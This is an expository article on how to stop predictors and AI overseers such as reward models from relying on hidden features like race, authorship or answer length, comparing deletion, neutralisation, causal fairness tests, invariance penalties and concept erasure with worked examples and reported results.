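Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examine a rule against using correlates of race in algorithms that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. In their data on 264,379 New York City cases, every input they considered was correlated with race, including age, the current charge, past convictions and the average income of the county of arrest. The rule would therefore leave the algorithm with no inputs.

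Yang and Dobbie also surveyed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use. None includes race, and all include either criminal history or some measure of past crime. Some include education and employment while others leave them out, and Yang and Dobbie could find no clear principle behind the choices. Keeping a useful correlate lets it stand in for race, but leaving it out discards all its information about the outcome, including the part that has nothing to do with race.

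### Blind in use, sighted in training

Another response is to use the feature only during training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* looks at methods of this kind that aim to equalise outcomes between groups. They penalise or constrain the model if it approves one group more often. The finished model never receives the group label, so it can raise one group's approval rate relative to the other's only by rewarding features that are more common in that group.

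If the other features fully reveal group membership, the blind model can do anything a model with the label could. Suppose a function $k$ recovers the label $a$ from the remaining input $z$. Then any rule $f(z, a)$ that uses the label gives the same outputs as $f(z, k(z))$, which formally doesn't use it. The paper argues that the second rule should be no less legally suspect than the first.

If the other features reveal membership only partly, a method that tries to equalise outcomes can end up rewarding an irrelevant trait. The paper simulates 2,000 job applicants and an employer who hires purely on work experience. The women average about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, and women tend to have longer hair. An ordinary classifier learns to use experience alone. It is 96% accurate and hires women at 26% of the rate for men. A method that sees gender only during training makes the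 two hiring rates almost equal by favouring long hair, and its accuracy falls to 74%. It reverses some of the ordinary classifier's decisions, rejecting several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience and accepting some long-haired men.

The paper also proves that, for the same hiring rates in each group, such a method can never be more accurate than openly setting a different threshold for each group. Open thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, so a better-qualified woman never loses out to a less qualified woman because of her hair. The blind methods also give developers an incentive to add features that predict gender and have nothing to do with the job, because adding them can improve the methods' measured performance.

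Wang and colleagues train reward models to give similar score distributions to answers of different lengths, which carries a related risk. If longer answers in the training data are better on average, equalising the scores means marking some of them down for reasons other than quality. The model could do this through features that accompany length, such as headings. A short answer with headings would then lose points for resembling a long one. Their experiments don't show that this happens, but a designer who trains a model this way should check for it.

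Recent theory describes the best that a blind predictor can do. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues compare "aware" predictors, which receive the protected attribute when they are in use, with "unaware" ones, which do not. Both must give two groups the same distribution of predictions, or nearly the same, and otherwise be as accurate as possible. Earlier work by Divol and Gaucher had shown that the best unaware predictor implicitly infers the attribute. It combines the ordinary prediction for a case with a measure of how strongly the case's features point to one group:

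$$\Delta(z) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid z)}{P(A=1)} - \frac{P(A=0 \mid z)}{P(A=0)}$$

With two groups of equal size, $\Delta$ is 1.6 for a case that has a 90% chance of belonging to the first group and 0.4 for a case with a 60% chance. One version of the method matches cases that point to opposite groups and moves their predictions towards each other, each in proportion to the size of its $\Delta$. If a case at 1.6 is matched with one at −0.4, the first prediction moves four times as far as the second. People who look more typical of their group therefore receive more correction, as with the hair in the hiring example.

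Generali Lince and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of guessing each person's group and then applying a correction designed for known groups. In their illustration, this left the original gap between the groups in place. Their method instead uses the probability that a person belongs to each group, but the mathematics covers only two groups. Equal distributions are also often the wrong target for an AI overseer, because a good judge should give higher scores to a model that writes better answers.

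### Keep the feature, then neutralise it

The remedy that this camp prefers aims to remove the feature's influence on the verdict without forcing outcomes to be equal. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. It has two steps:

1. Train the model with the hidden feature included as an input.
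2. When using the model, set that input to its average value for every case.

In the example, a scorer that receives the author's name during training can fit the labels perfectly with $Q + 0.5A$. It doesn't need to give the stock phrase any weight, because the phrase adds no information about the label once the author is known. The designer then sets $A$ to its average of 0.5 for every answer. Every score becomes $Q + 0.25$, and the gap is zero. The added 0.25 doesn't affect comparisons between answers, because it is the same for all of them.

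Deleting the name before training removes the input that would have absorbed the raters' bias, so the model learns to associate that bias with the phrase instead. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate the difference with an invented population of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the white defendants have a criminal record. In the invented data, both having a record and being Black predict missing a court date.

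| How the model treats race | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Deletes it | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Trains with it, then neutralises it | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

When the model's inputs include race, a criminal record adds 54 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk. When race is left out, a record adds 71 points, because it also acts as a proxy for race. The formula for the remaining gap gives the same result. A record explains about a quarter of the variance in race here, so about a quarter of race's separate effect on predicted risk (8 of 33 points) remains after race is deleted.

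The effects in the real New York data were much smaller. With race included, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date than otherwise similar white defendants. In a linear model like this one, proxies can add back at most that much to the average gap. Deleting race changed the effect of a drunk-driving charge from −6.4 to −7.2 points and hardly changed most of the other weights. Yang and Dobbie nevertheless report that their remedies would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with common algorithms. Small changes in a score can move many people across a cut-off, which may explain part of the reduction.

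Pope and Sydnor illustrate their method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, an American programme that uses predictions about unemployed people to decide whom to help. They report that the method eliminates proxy effects and preserves accuracy better than leaving out the contentious variables, because a correlated input keeps whatever predictive power it has within each group.

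The second step needs some care when the overseer is complex. A neural network may treat an answer differently in several ways depending on its author, and it has never received an input with $A$ set to one half, so the designer can instead score each answer twice, once with each value of $A$, and average the results. The first step can also go wrong. If the stock phrase almost always appears when $A$ is 1, the network may fit the labels about equally well by giving weight to the phrase instead of the author, and neutralising $A$ would not remove that weight.

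Yang and Dobbie's second remedy is to train only on white defendants and apply the resulting model to everyone. An AI overseer could similarly be trained only on answers that lack the hidden feature. In the example, the labels on those answers equal $Q$, so the scorer has no bias to learn. This approach also helps when the same clue means different things in the two groups. But it uses less data, and a model trained only on short answers, for example, may judge long ones badly.

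### What the remedy requires

Someone has to record the feature, at least for the training data. Lenders and employers often don't know an applicant's race. AI developers can usually record features more easily, since they generate many of the answers themselves and can count the words in all of them. Features such as flattery are harder to record because a person or another model has to judge whether they are present.

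Errors in the record bring some of the bias back. Suppose the phrase matches the author 90% of the time and the recorded author is also right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the phrase. The phrase still helps the scorer tell who really wrote the answer, so it regains some weight. Neutralising the recorded author then leaves 39% of the raters' bias, compared with 64% if the designer had deleted the record. If the record is right 99% of the time, about 7% remains.

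When the overseer judges people, using the feature may be illegal. Yang and Dobbie say that, in the mainstream legal view, putting race into a government algorithm probably violates the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. They also note that Regulation B bars lenders from using factors such as race, sex and marital status in statistically derived credit scores. They argue that their remedy follows the principle behind the constitutional rule, because two defendants who differ only in race always receive the same prediction. But they are arguing for a change in the prevailing view, so a designer can't treat their position as settled law. The legal objection matters little for most of the features that AI developers want to hide, since no discrimination law covers a language model's authorship or an answer's length.

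Neutralising a feature still leaves every other input with the weight justified by what it predicts independently of that feature. This is why a gap of 27 points remains in the invented population after the model has neutralised race. More of the Black defendants have a criminal record, and a record predicts missed court dates among defendants of the same race. Similarly, a reward model that neutralises length will still reward completeness, and complete answers will still tend to be longer.

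The designer may want that, but the input itself can be biased. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, their criminal records exaggerate how much their behaviour differs from other people's. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, go further than neutralising race. They compare the inputs of people who would behave the same way if released and remove the remaining differences between groups. Courts never see how a detained defendant would have behaved, so the researchers rely on New York's almost random assignment of bail judges. They report that the resulting algorithms eliminate this form of discrimination and predict more accurately.

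Their method requires an outcome to check the inputs against, such as a missed court date. An AI overseer that judges essay quality often has no such outcome, only the opinions of raters who may share the bias. The designer then has to decide which of the feature's effects should count, and can't get the answer from a regression on the raters' labels.

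## The case for a causal test

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for that, their chances were slightly better than men's. Gender still affected who got in, because it affected where people applied. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the case to argue that fairness depends on how an attribute affects a decision. If choice of department is an acceptable route, the university did nothing wrong. Neither deleting gender from the files nor including it settles whether that route is acceptable. Supporters of a causal test therefore want designers to work out how a hidden feature can affect the verdict and decide which routes to forbid.

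### An insurer that never sees race

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. The insurer can see what car someone drives but not how aggressive they are. Drivers of one race are more likely to choose red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

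To put numbers on this, let $A$ be 1 for drivers of that race and 0 for the rest, with half the drivers in each group. Let $U$ be a driver's aggression, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Let $X$ be the redness of the car and $Y$ the accident rate, measured from the average:

$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = U$$

An insurer that never sees race and fits a straight line to its data will predict $0.8X - 0.4$. On average, its predictions are 0.8 higher for the group that likes red cars, although the two groups have the same accident rate. Deleting race here creates a bias that was not in the labels. An insurer that also uses race will predict $X - A$, which equals $U$ and is right for every driver. Kusner and colleagues prove this for any linear model with the same causal structure.

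Training with race and then neutralising it, by giving every driver the average value of $A$, would be worse still. The prediction would become $X - 0.5$, and the gap between the groups would grow to a full point. That remedy worked perfectly for the raters who gave one author a bonus because authorship had changed the labels themselves, whereas race in this example changes only a clue to the label.

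### The definition

A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, along with everything that the attribute affects, would leave the distribution of predictions for that person unchanged:

$$P\big(\hat Y_{a}(U)=y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{a'}(U)=y \mid x, a\big)$$

$\hat Y$ is the prediction and $y$ is any possible value of it. $A$ is the protected attribute, $a$ is the person's actual value and $a'$ is any alternative. $X$ is everything else on record, with actual value $x$. $U$ stands for background causes that the attribute doesn't affect, such as aggression. The subscript on $\hat Y$ is the value we set the attribute to, letting that change carry through to everything the attribute affects. Both sides are conditional on the same facts, $x$ and $a$, because the question is about this person, not someone similar in the other group.

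Checking the definition takes three steps. Take a driver with $A=1$ and $X=1.5$:

1. Infer the background causes from the record. Here $U = 0.5$.
2. Change the attribute to $A=0$.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The car's redness falls to 0.5.

The prediction of the insurer that never sees race drops from 0.8 to 0, so it is unfair. The other insurer's prediction stays at 0.5.

This standard conflicts with the main appeal of deletion, that cases with the same remaining input get the same verdict. Under the fair predictor $X - A$, two people with identical cars get different predictions if their races differ, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group that likes red cars anyway. Kusner and colleagues accept this because their definition compares a person with the same person in a different group, and two people with the same car may differ in aggression.

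Adding race to the model doesn't always help. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts arrests from residents' race and neighbourhood. Segregation affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A model with both inputs would predict arrests well, but its predictions would still change with race, because race affects neighbourhood, which affects arrests. The same happens when an attribute affects the outcome directly, as when discrimination holds back women's careers after university. In these cases the predictor has to rely on the background causes alone.

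Kusner and colleagues tried this with records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these. One fair model estimated a hidden variable, "knowledge", that influences all the scores. Another used only the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the variables, 0.894 with race and sex deleted, 0.918 for the model based on unexplained parts and 0.929 for the one based on knowledge. The fair models' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than the unrestricted model's, though these models are fair only if the causal assumptions are right.

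### Routes that may stay open

The basic definition forbids every route from the attribute to the prediction, which is often too strict. Under it, Berkeley's admissions would count as discriminatory even if sex affected them only through applicants' choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore let designers mark a variable as resolving if they accept how the attribute influences it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute can reach it by a route that avoids all the resolving variables. Kusner and colleagues offer a similar variant that holds acceptable variables at their actual values while changing the attribute.

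Answer length shows why a grader needs this distinction. Suppose developers tell a model to write longer answers to some prompts. These answers cover more of the points the user needs, but they also contain padding. A designer would want to reward the extra coverage and ignore the padding, so the number of points covered is a resolving variable.

Let $A$ be 1 if the model received the instruction and $E$ the number of points covered. Suppose that each point takes 40 words, the instruction adds 100 words of padding, and $N$ is the number of words of useful explanation, which doesn't depend on the instruction. The word count is

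$$X = 40E + 100A + N$$

A grader that gives credit for each word to reward explanation also rewards padding. If it has a record of which answers followed the instruction, it can subtract 100 words from those answers before giving credit. If it has only the points covered and the word count, the sure way to stop rewarding padding is to ignore length, but then useful explanation earns no credit either. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude more generally that a predictor without access to the attribute has no principled way to block the attribute's forbidden influences without also blocking permitted ones.

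They also describe a more lenient rule, which allows every route except those that pass through variables the designer has named as proxies. A predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ to a different value would not change the distribution of its outputs:

$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

The term $do(P=p)$ means that someone sets the proxy to $p$, as in an experiment, instead of observing that value. If the proxy is padding, a grader can satisfy this rule by counting the padding and subtracting it from the total length.

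Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that deleting a proxy is enough if the proxy has no effect on the remaining inputs. The name at the top of an answer meets this condition, because changing the name would not change the text. Deleting it therefore removes the influence of the name but not the influence of the author's style, because a different author would have written different text. Deleting a field that records the amount of padding would not help much either, since the padding would still make the answer longer. So whether deletion is enough depends partly on whether the designer wants to stop the judge from reacting to the name or from reacting to anything the author did.

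### Where the causal graph comes from

A causal test relies on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and data alone often can't show which graph is right. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that produce the same data. In one, the attribute affects a feature, and the feature determines the outcome. In the other, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and both affect the feature. The best predictor gives the same outputs in each. If the designer has marked the feature as resolving, the predictor discriminates only in the second graph, and no statistical test on the data can show which graph is right.

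Kusner and colleagues concede that counterfactual assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even when researchers can intervene on every variable, because nobody observes the same person with two different values of the attribute. They recommend treating the causal model as a conjecture and revising it when new evidence contradicts it. When several models are plausible, a designer can look for a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them.

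A designer could settle for average effects, which experiments can measure. Kusner and colleagues object that the average effect could be zero even if a system discriminated strongly against half the people and favoured the other half just as strongly.

AI developers have some advantages in causal testing. It's hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, but developers can easily swap an author label, and they can rerun a model with an instruction removed. However, a rerun produces a new answer and doesn't show what the original answer would have been without the instruction. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with length, since it's very hard to produce the 50-word counterpart of a given 100-word response.

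### Does it reduce to equal rates?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. It needs no causal graph, and critics consider it crude because it ignores real differences between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal test is effectively equivalent to demographic parity.

Half of the argument holds in the simplest case. If a score depends only on background causes, and those causes have the same distribution in every group, then the scores also have the same distribution in every group. This is true of the insurer that uses $X - A$.

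The other half claims that any predictor with equal distributions can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. The proof declares the predictor's own output to be the background cause $U$, so changing the group leaves $U$ unchanged by construction. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this step confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause.

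Silva's counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations each person's score lies above or below their group's average. These standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. If the scores people would have as women and as men are perfectly correlated, a woman two standard deviations above the average for women would have been two above the average for men had she been a man. If the correlation is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, her expected position as a man is only one standard deviation above the average, with a spread of 0.87 around it. The correlation can't be estimated from data, because nobody has a score in both situations.

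Silva is right that the two rules are not equivalent, and Rosenblatt and Witter's proof works only because they can choose the causal model. Their experiments are harder to dismiss. On the law school data, they took ordinary predictions and rescaled them within each combination of race and sex so that all the groups matched. The error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for Kusner and colleagues' model based on hidden knowledge, and both passed a test for equal medians across groups. Kusner and colleagues' other model had a smaller error, 0.908, but clearly failed the test. Rescaling also preserved the order of people within each group, which the causal models changed. A designer who only wants equal distributions can get them more easily without a causal model.

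In the simplest version of the test, forbidding every route from authorship to an AI judge's score would equalise two models' scores even when one writes better answers. The designer can avoid this by marking answer quality as resolving, which means authorship may affect the score through quality. But someone then has to measure quality separately from the judge's biased verdicts.

### Can it leave everyone worse off?

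*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a prediction can violate counterfactual fairness and still be fair. Its example is a prediction of accident rates that a protected attribute influences only indirectly. Rosenblatt and Witter also cite Nilforoshan and colleagues, who warned in 2022 of a gap between causal definitions of fairness and their consequences.

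That gap can hurt everyone. Suppose a drug improves the health of everyone in one group by one unit and harms everyone in another group by the same amount, and doctors know only which group each patient belongs to. Counterfactual fairness requires doctors to treat everyone with the same probability, $p$. The first group then gains $p$ on average and the second loses $p$. If doctors could use group membership, they would treat only the first group, which would gain 1 while the second lost nothing. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, both groups are worse off under the fair rule.

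A supporter of the causal test can reply that the designer forbade the wrong route, since doctors should be allowed to consider how a patient will respond to a drug. That is a good answer, but it means the test protects people only if the designer forbids the right routes.

### Invariance in reward models

For a reward model, the same idea is called counterfactual invariance, a concept that Wang and colleagues take from work by Veitch and colleagues in 2021. Let $T$ be a prompt together with its answer, and let $T(z)$ be what that text would have been if the unwanted feature had taken the value $z$. A reward model $r$ is invariant if

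$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Training directly on this condition would require pairs of texts that differ only in the feature and its effects. Wang and colleagues instead use a condition that their causal graph implies, which is that the scores of an invariant model must be statistically independent of the feature. To encourage this, they add their penalty on differences between bins of answers to the usual training objective and minimise

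$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

averaged over the training data. The first term fits the raters' choices, with $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score difference into a probability. $P_m$ is the distribution for answers in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, looks for the function, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between two bins. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues describe it as aligning the model's internal representations, but the objective they print compares the rewards.

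This penalty is a form of demographic parity, so Silva's objection applies to it. Scores can have the same distribution in every length bin even if individual answers would have scored differently at another length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition. They also test a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with each other, and likewise for rejected ones. This version allows long answers to score higher overall if raters preferred them more often, so it removes less of any bias already in the labels.

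Both versions need labels for the unwanted feature. In the experiments, the unwanted features were the presence of a phrase, answer length, review topic and the demographic groups a text mentions.

The experiment with "Yes, you are right." is a narrower test of flattery than it appears, because the user in each prompt suggests the correct answer and the phrase is therefore true. The result shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not that a model will stop endorsing users' mistakes.

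In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered training data made up of product and film reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. They then trained Llama-3 8B to classify reviews as positive or negative, and measured its accuracy and how much the topic swayed its answers. The table gives averages over three topics per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the topic, and bias is shown as a size, regardless of direction.

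| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% accurate, bias 13.9 | 99%, bias 0.6 | 98%, bias 3.8 |
| IMDB | 74% accurate, bias 18.2 | 58%, bias 6.2 | 88%, bias 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67% accurate, bias 9.9 | 82%, bias 1.8 | 65%, bias 2.3 |

The penalty reduced average bias on every dataset, but its effect on accuracy varied a lot. On IMDB, the conditional version was not much more accurate than chance, and a model that guesses will show little bias because it has learned little.

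For discrimination, they selected 35,567 conversations that mention demographic traits, grouped similar traits into 60 bins, and trained on 90% of the conversations. On a test that varies the age, race and gender of people in hypothetical decisions, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when the test only implied people's gender, the conditional version discriminated more than the ordinary model, scoring 0.264 against 0.181.

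Ng and colleagues also tested the penalty and found much smaller benefits. They varied how often the misleading cue matched the right answer and recorded each model's worst accuracy. For the agreeable phrase, this time with some users suggesting wrong answers, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.47 to 0.54. For review topics, it raised it from 0.31 to 0.34, while random scoring achieved 0.49. Their own method reached 0.63 for the phrase and 0.60 for review topics. They had a reason to want the penalty to do worse than their method, and they used a much smaller language model, but their results suggest that the large gains on Yelp won't appear everywhere.

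### Doing without labels

A designer can't label a feature that nobody has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a reward model on preferences alone. The model splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one, the "causal" part. Training limits how much information this part can carry. A second predictor learns to predict the raters' choices from the other part, while training changes that part to make the predictions fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so that the model can't throw information away.

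One test of the factored reward model used training conversations in which the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was added to 30% of both. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, down 11.4 points from 70.6% when trained and tested on clean data. The factored model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 72.3% to 70.6%. On mathematics problems, the factored model's average reward also hardly varied with answer length.

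The benefits carried over to the policies trained on these rewards. With an ordinary reward model, the policy solved 67.8% of test problems from the sources used in training and 83.1% of those from other sources. With the factored model, it solved 74.0% and 89.6%. The best competing method came close, at 72.5% and 88.5%.

It's not obvious why splitting the representation should remove a bias that raters consistently hold. If a phrase helps predict their choices, training should push it into the part that determines the score. The limit on information may explain much of the result, because an earlier method with a similar limit but no split lost only 4.0 points when the phrase was added.

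Ng and colleagues' theory points to the same weakness. They prove that a model can in principle use differences between raters to separate genuine factors from spurious ones, without labels for the spurious ones. One condition is that no spurious factor influences every rater, so a preference for long answers shared by all raters would violate it. Their experiments, however, used such labels.

### Fairness constraints on the reward

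*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called Faro, which adds fairness constraints to the training of a reward model. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the model to fit the raters' choices while keeping a weighted sum of the constraint violations low. The other raises the weight on any constraint the model still violates. To keep the number of constraints manageable, Faro compares each demographic group with a single reference group instead of comparing every pair.

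The method needs a demographic label for every training example. One of its three variants, which Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, also needs an attribute that the model is allowed to consider, such as age. This variant requires equal rates among people with the same value of the permitted attribute. Despite its name, that is closer to demographic parity with one resolving variable, because it doesn't test what would have happened to anyone under a different attribute.

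Reward models were trained on PRISM, a set of preferences with information about the people who gave them, and then used to choose answers on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the right response is that the answer is unknown. The table shows the bias score for those questions, and a lower score is better.

| Language model | Original | Equal rates | Equalised odds | Equal rates given a permitted attribute |
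|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Equalised odds, a related rule, requires equal rates among cases with the same outcome. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions never fell by more than about 1.3 points, and for Phi-3 it rose. The baseline is the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from the new data rather than the constraints.

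Choi and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a Faro reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, up to a small error. The BBQ results don't test this, because the reward model only picked from existing answers.

In its simplest variant, Faro equalises across groups the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the human rater preferred. If raters in every group favour long answers, a reward model that copies this habit equally well for every group satisfies the constraint. Faro can therefore stop a reward model from serving some groups worse than others, but it won't remove a bias that all the raters share.

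## The case for erasing the feature inside the overseer

A language model that screens résumés can pick up an applicant's race from a name, a college or membership of a club. Someone redacting the résumés has to find every such clue. But the model may combine the clues into one internal estimate of the applicant's race, in which case a designer could remove that estimate and leave the text alone. This is the idea behind concept erasure. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has found that language models often represent a concept as a direction among the numbers they compute, and erasure relies on this finding. Erasure can work on a finished model, unlike the penalties that Wang and colleagues apply while training a reward model.

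### Subtracting a direction

At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Suppose a designer collects the overseer's activations for many answers and records which of two AI models wrote each one. If the average point for one model's answers differs from the average for the other's, a classifier can use that difference to tell which model wrote an answer.

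Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to remove the difference with the smallest possible change to the activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from every point.
2. Rescale the space so that the points spread equally in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. This is called whitening.
3. Find the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and measure how far each point lies along it.
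4. Undo the rescaling for that component alone, and subtract it from the original point.

In symbols, the edited activations are

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - E[X])$$

Here $x$ is the original point, $E[X]$ is the average, $W$ does the whitening, $P$ keeps only the component along the chosen direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Erasing a feature with two values removes one direction. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, is far more destructive. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while the older method deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind.

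After the subtraction, both groups have the same average. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its average score for a group is its score for the group's average point. It therefore gives both groups the same average score. Belrose and colleagues prove the stronger result that no linear classifier can predict the feature better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training objectives for linear classifiers. The proof shows that a linear classifier can do no better on the real points than it would if we replaced each point with its group's average, which would make all the points identical.

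A nonlinear classifier may still identify which model wrote an answer after LEACE is applied. Suppose one activation is always 0 for the first model's answers, while for the second model's it is 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to subtract, but a classifier that checks whether the activation is far from 0 can identify the author every time. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that there is no practical way to block nonlinear classifiers in general without damaging other information.

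### What a new classifier can still read

Before LEACE, a popular way to remove an attribute was adversarial training. One part of a network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the internal representation, while the rest is trained to do the main task and make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning about this method in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

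Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative, with an adversary trying to read the author's race. The race labels were predicted from each author's location and choice of words, so the text was unusually revealing. After training, the adversary was right 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, since the data contained equal numbers from each group. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, which reached 56%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. When the main task was to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier predicted race with 63.1% accuracy.

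Adversarial training removed some information, since without it the figures on the original data would have been 64.5% for the sentiment task and 71.5% for the mention task. But the network had only learned to defeat the particular adversary it was trained against. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the 56% figure only to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

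LEACE improves on this because its guarantee covers every linear classifier, including ones not yet trained. In practice, though, nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the erased feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove attributes such as smiling from four vision models' representations of celebrity photographs. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier scored an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90. LEACE guarantees a perfect result when a designer checks the erasure with a linear classifier on the fitting data, so that check can't reveal what other information remains.

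A more powerful classifier might still recover authorship after erasure, but this matters less for an overseer than for someone trying to keep a secret, because many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If the designer erases authorship from that layer and leaves the weights unchanged, the average score can't differ between the two authors.

### When the feature goes with merit

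Belrose and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, their condition is equivalent to demographic parity, so it causes problems when one group really does have more good cases.

He and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to share activations from X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. A perfect linear detector that gives 1 to a collapsed lung and 0 to a healthy one would therefore average 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the others. Erasure has to make these averages equal, and the simplest way is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube. A collapsed lung then scores 0.23 if the patient has a tube and 1 if not.

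LEACE had a similar effect on the real detector, reducing its AUC from 0.907 to 0.731 and making collapsed lungs with a tube harder to detect than those without. A nonlinear detector's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The erasure also didn't hide the tubes very well. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still tell which patients had tubes, with an AUC of 0.771 within each diagnosis, down from 0.870.

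He and colleagues prove that part of this is unavoidable. If the hidden feature is correlated with the task, any edit that makes it linearly unreadable both across all cases and among cases with the same correct answer must also destroy the linear signal for the task. So if one AI model writes good answers more often than another, a judge with authorship erased in this way will tend to score that model's good answers below equally good ones from the other model.

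The same problem probably explains an odd result in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested how well a classifier identified each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap in how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, and accuracy rose by less than one point. This happened even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those representations overall. The representations of male and female nurses, for example, could still differ, and the refitted classifier could use that difference.

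He and colleagues propose removing only the group differences that remain among cases with the same correct answer. On the X-rays, this brought the linear detector back to 0.865 and left the tubes about as hard to read within each diagnosis as LEACE had. On the photographs, it helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated, and the average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. To apply this method to a judge, a designer would need unbiased quality labels as well as a record of authorship.

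### Switching features off by hand

Labels are no help if the hidden feature always accompanies the right answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. It was impossible to tell from the labels whether the task was to identify profession or gender. The researchers were partly concerned with AI training, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may fit the training rewards equally well.

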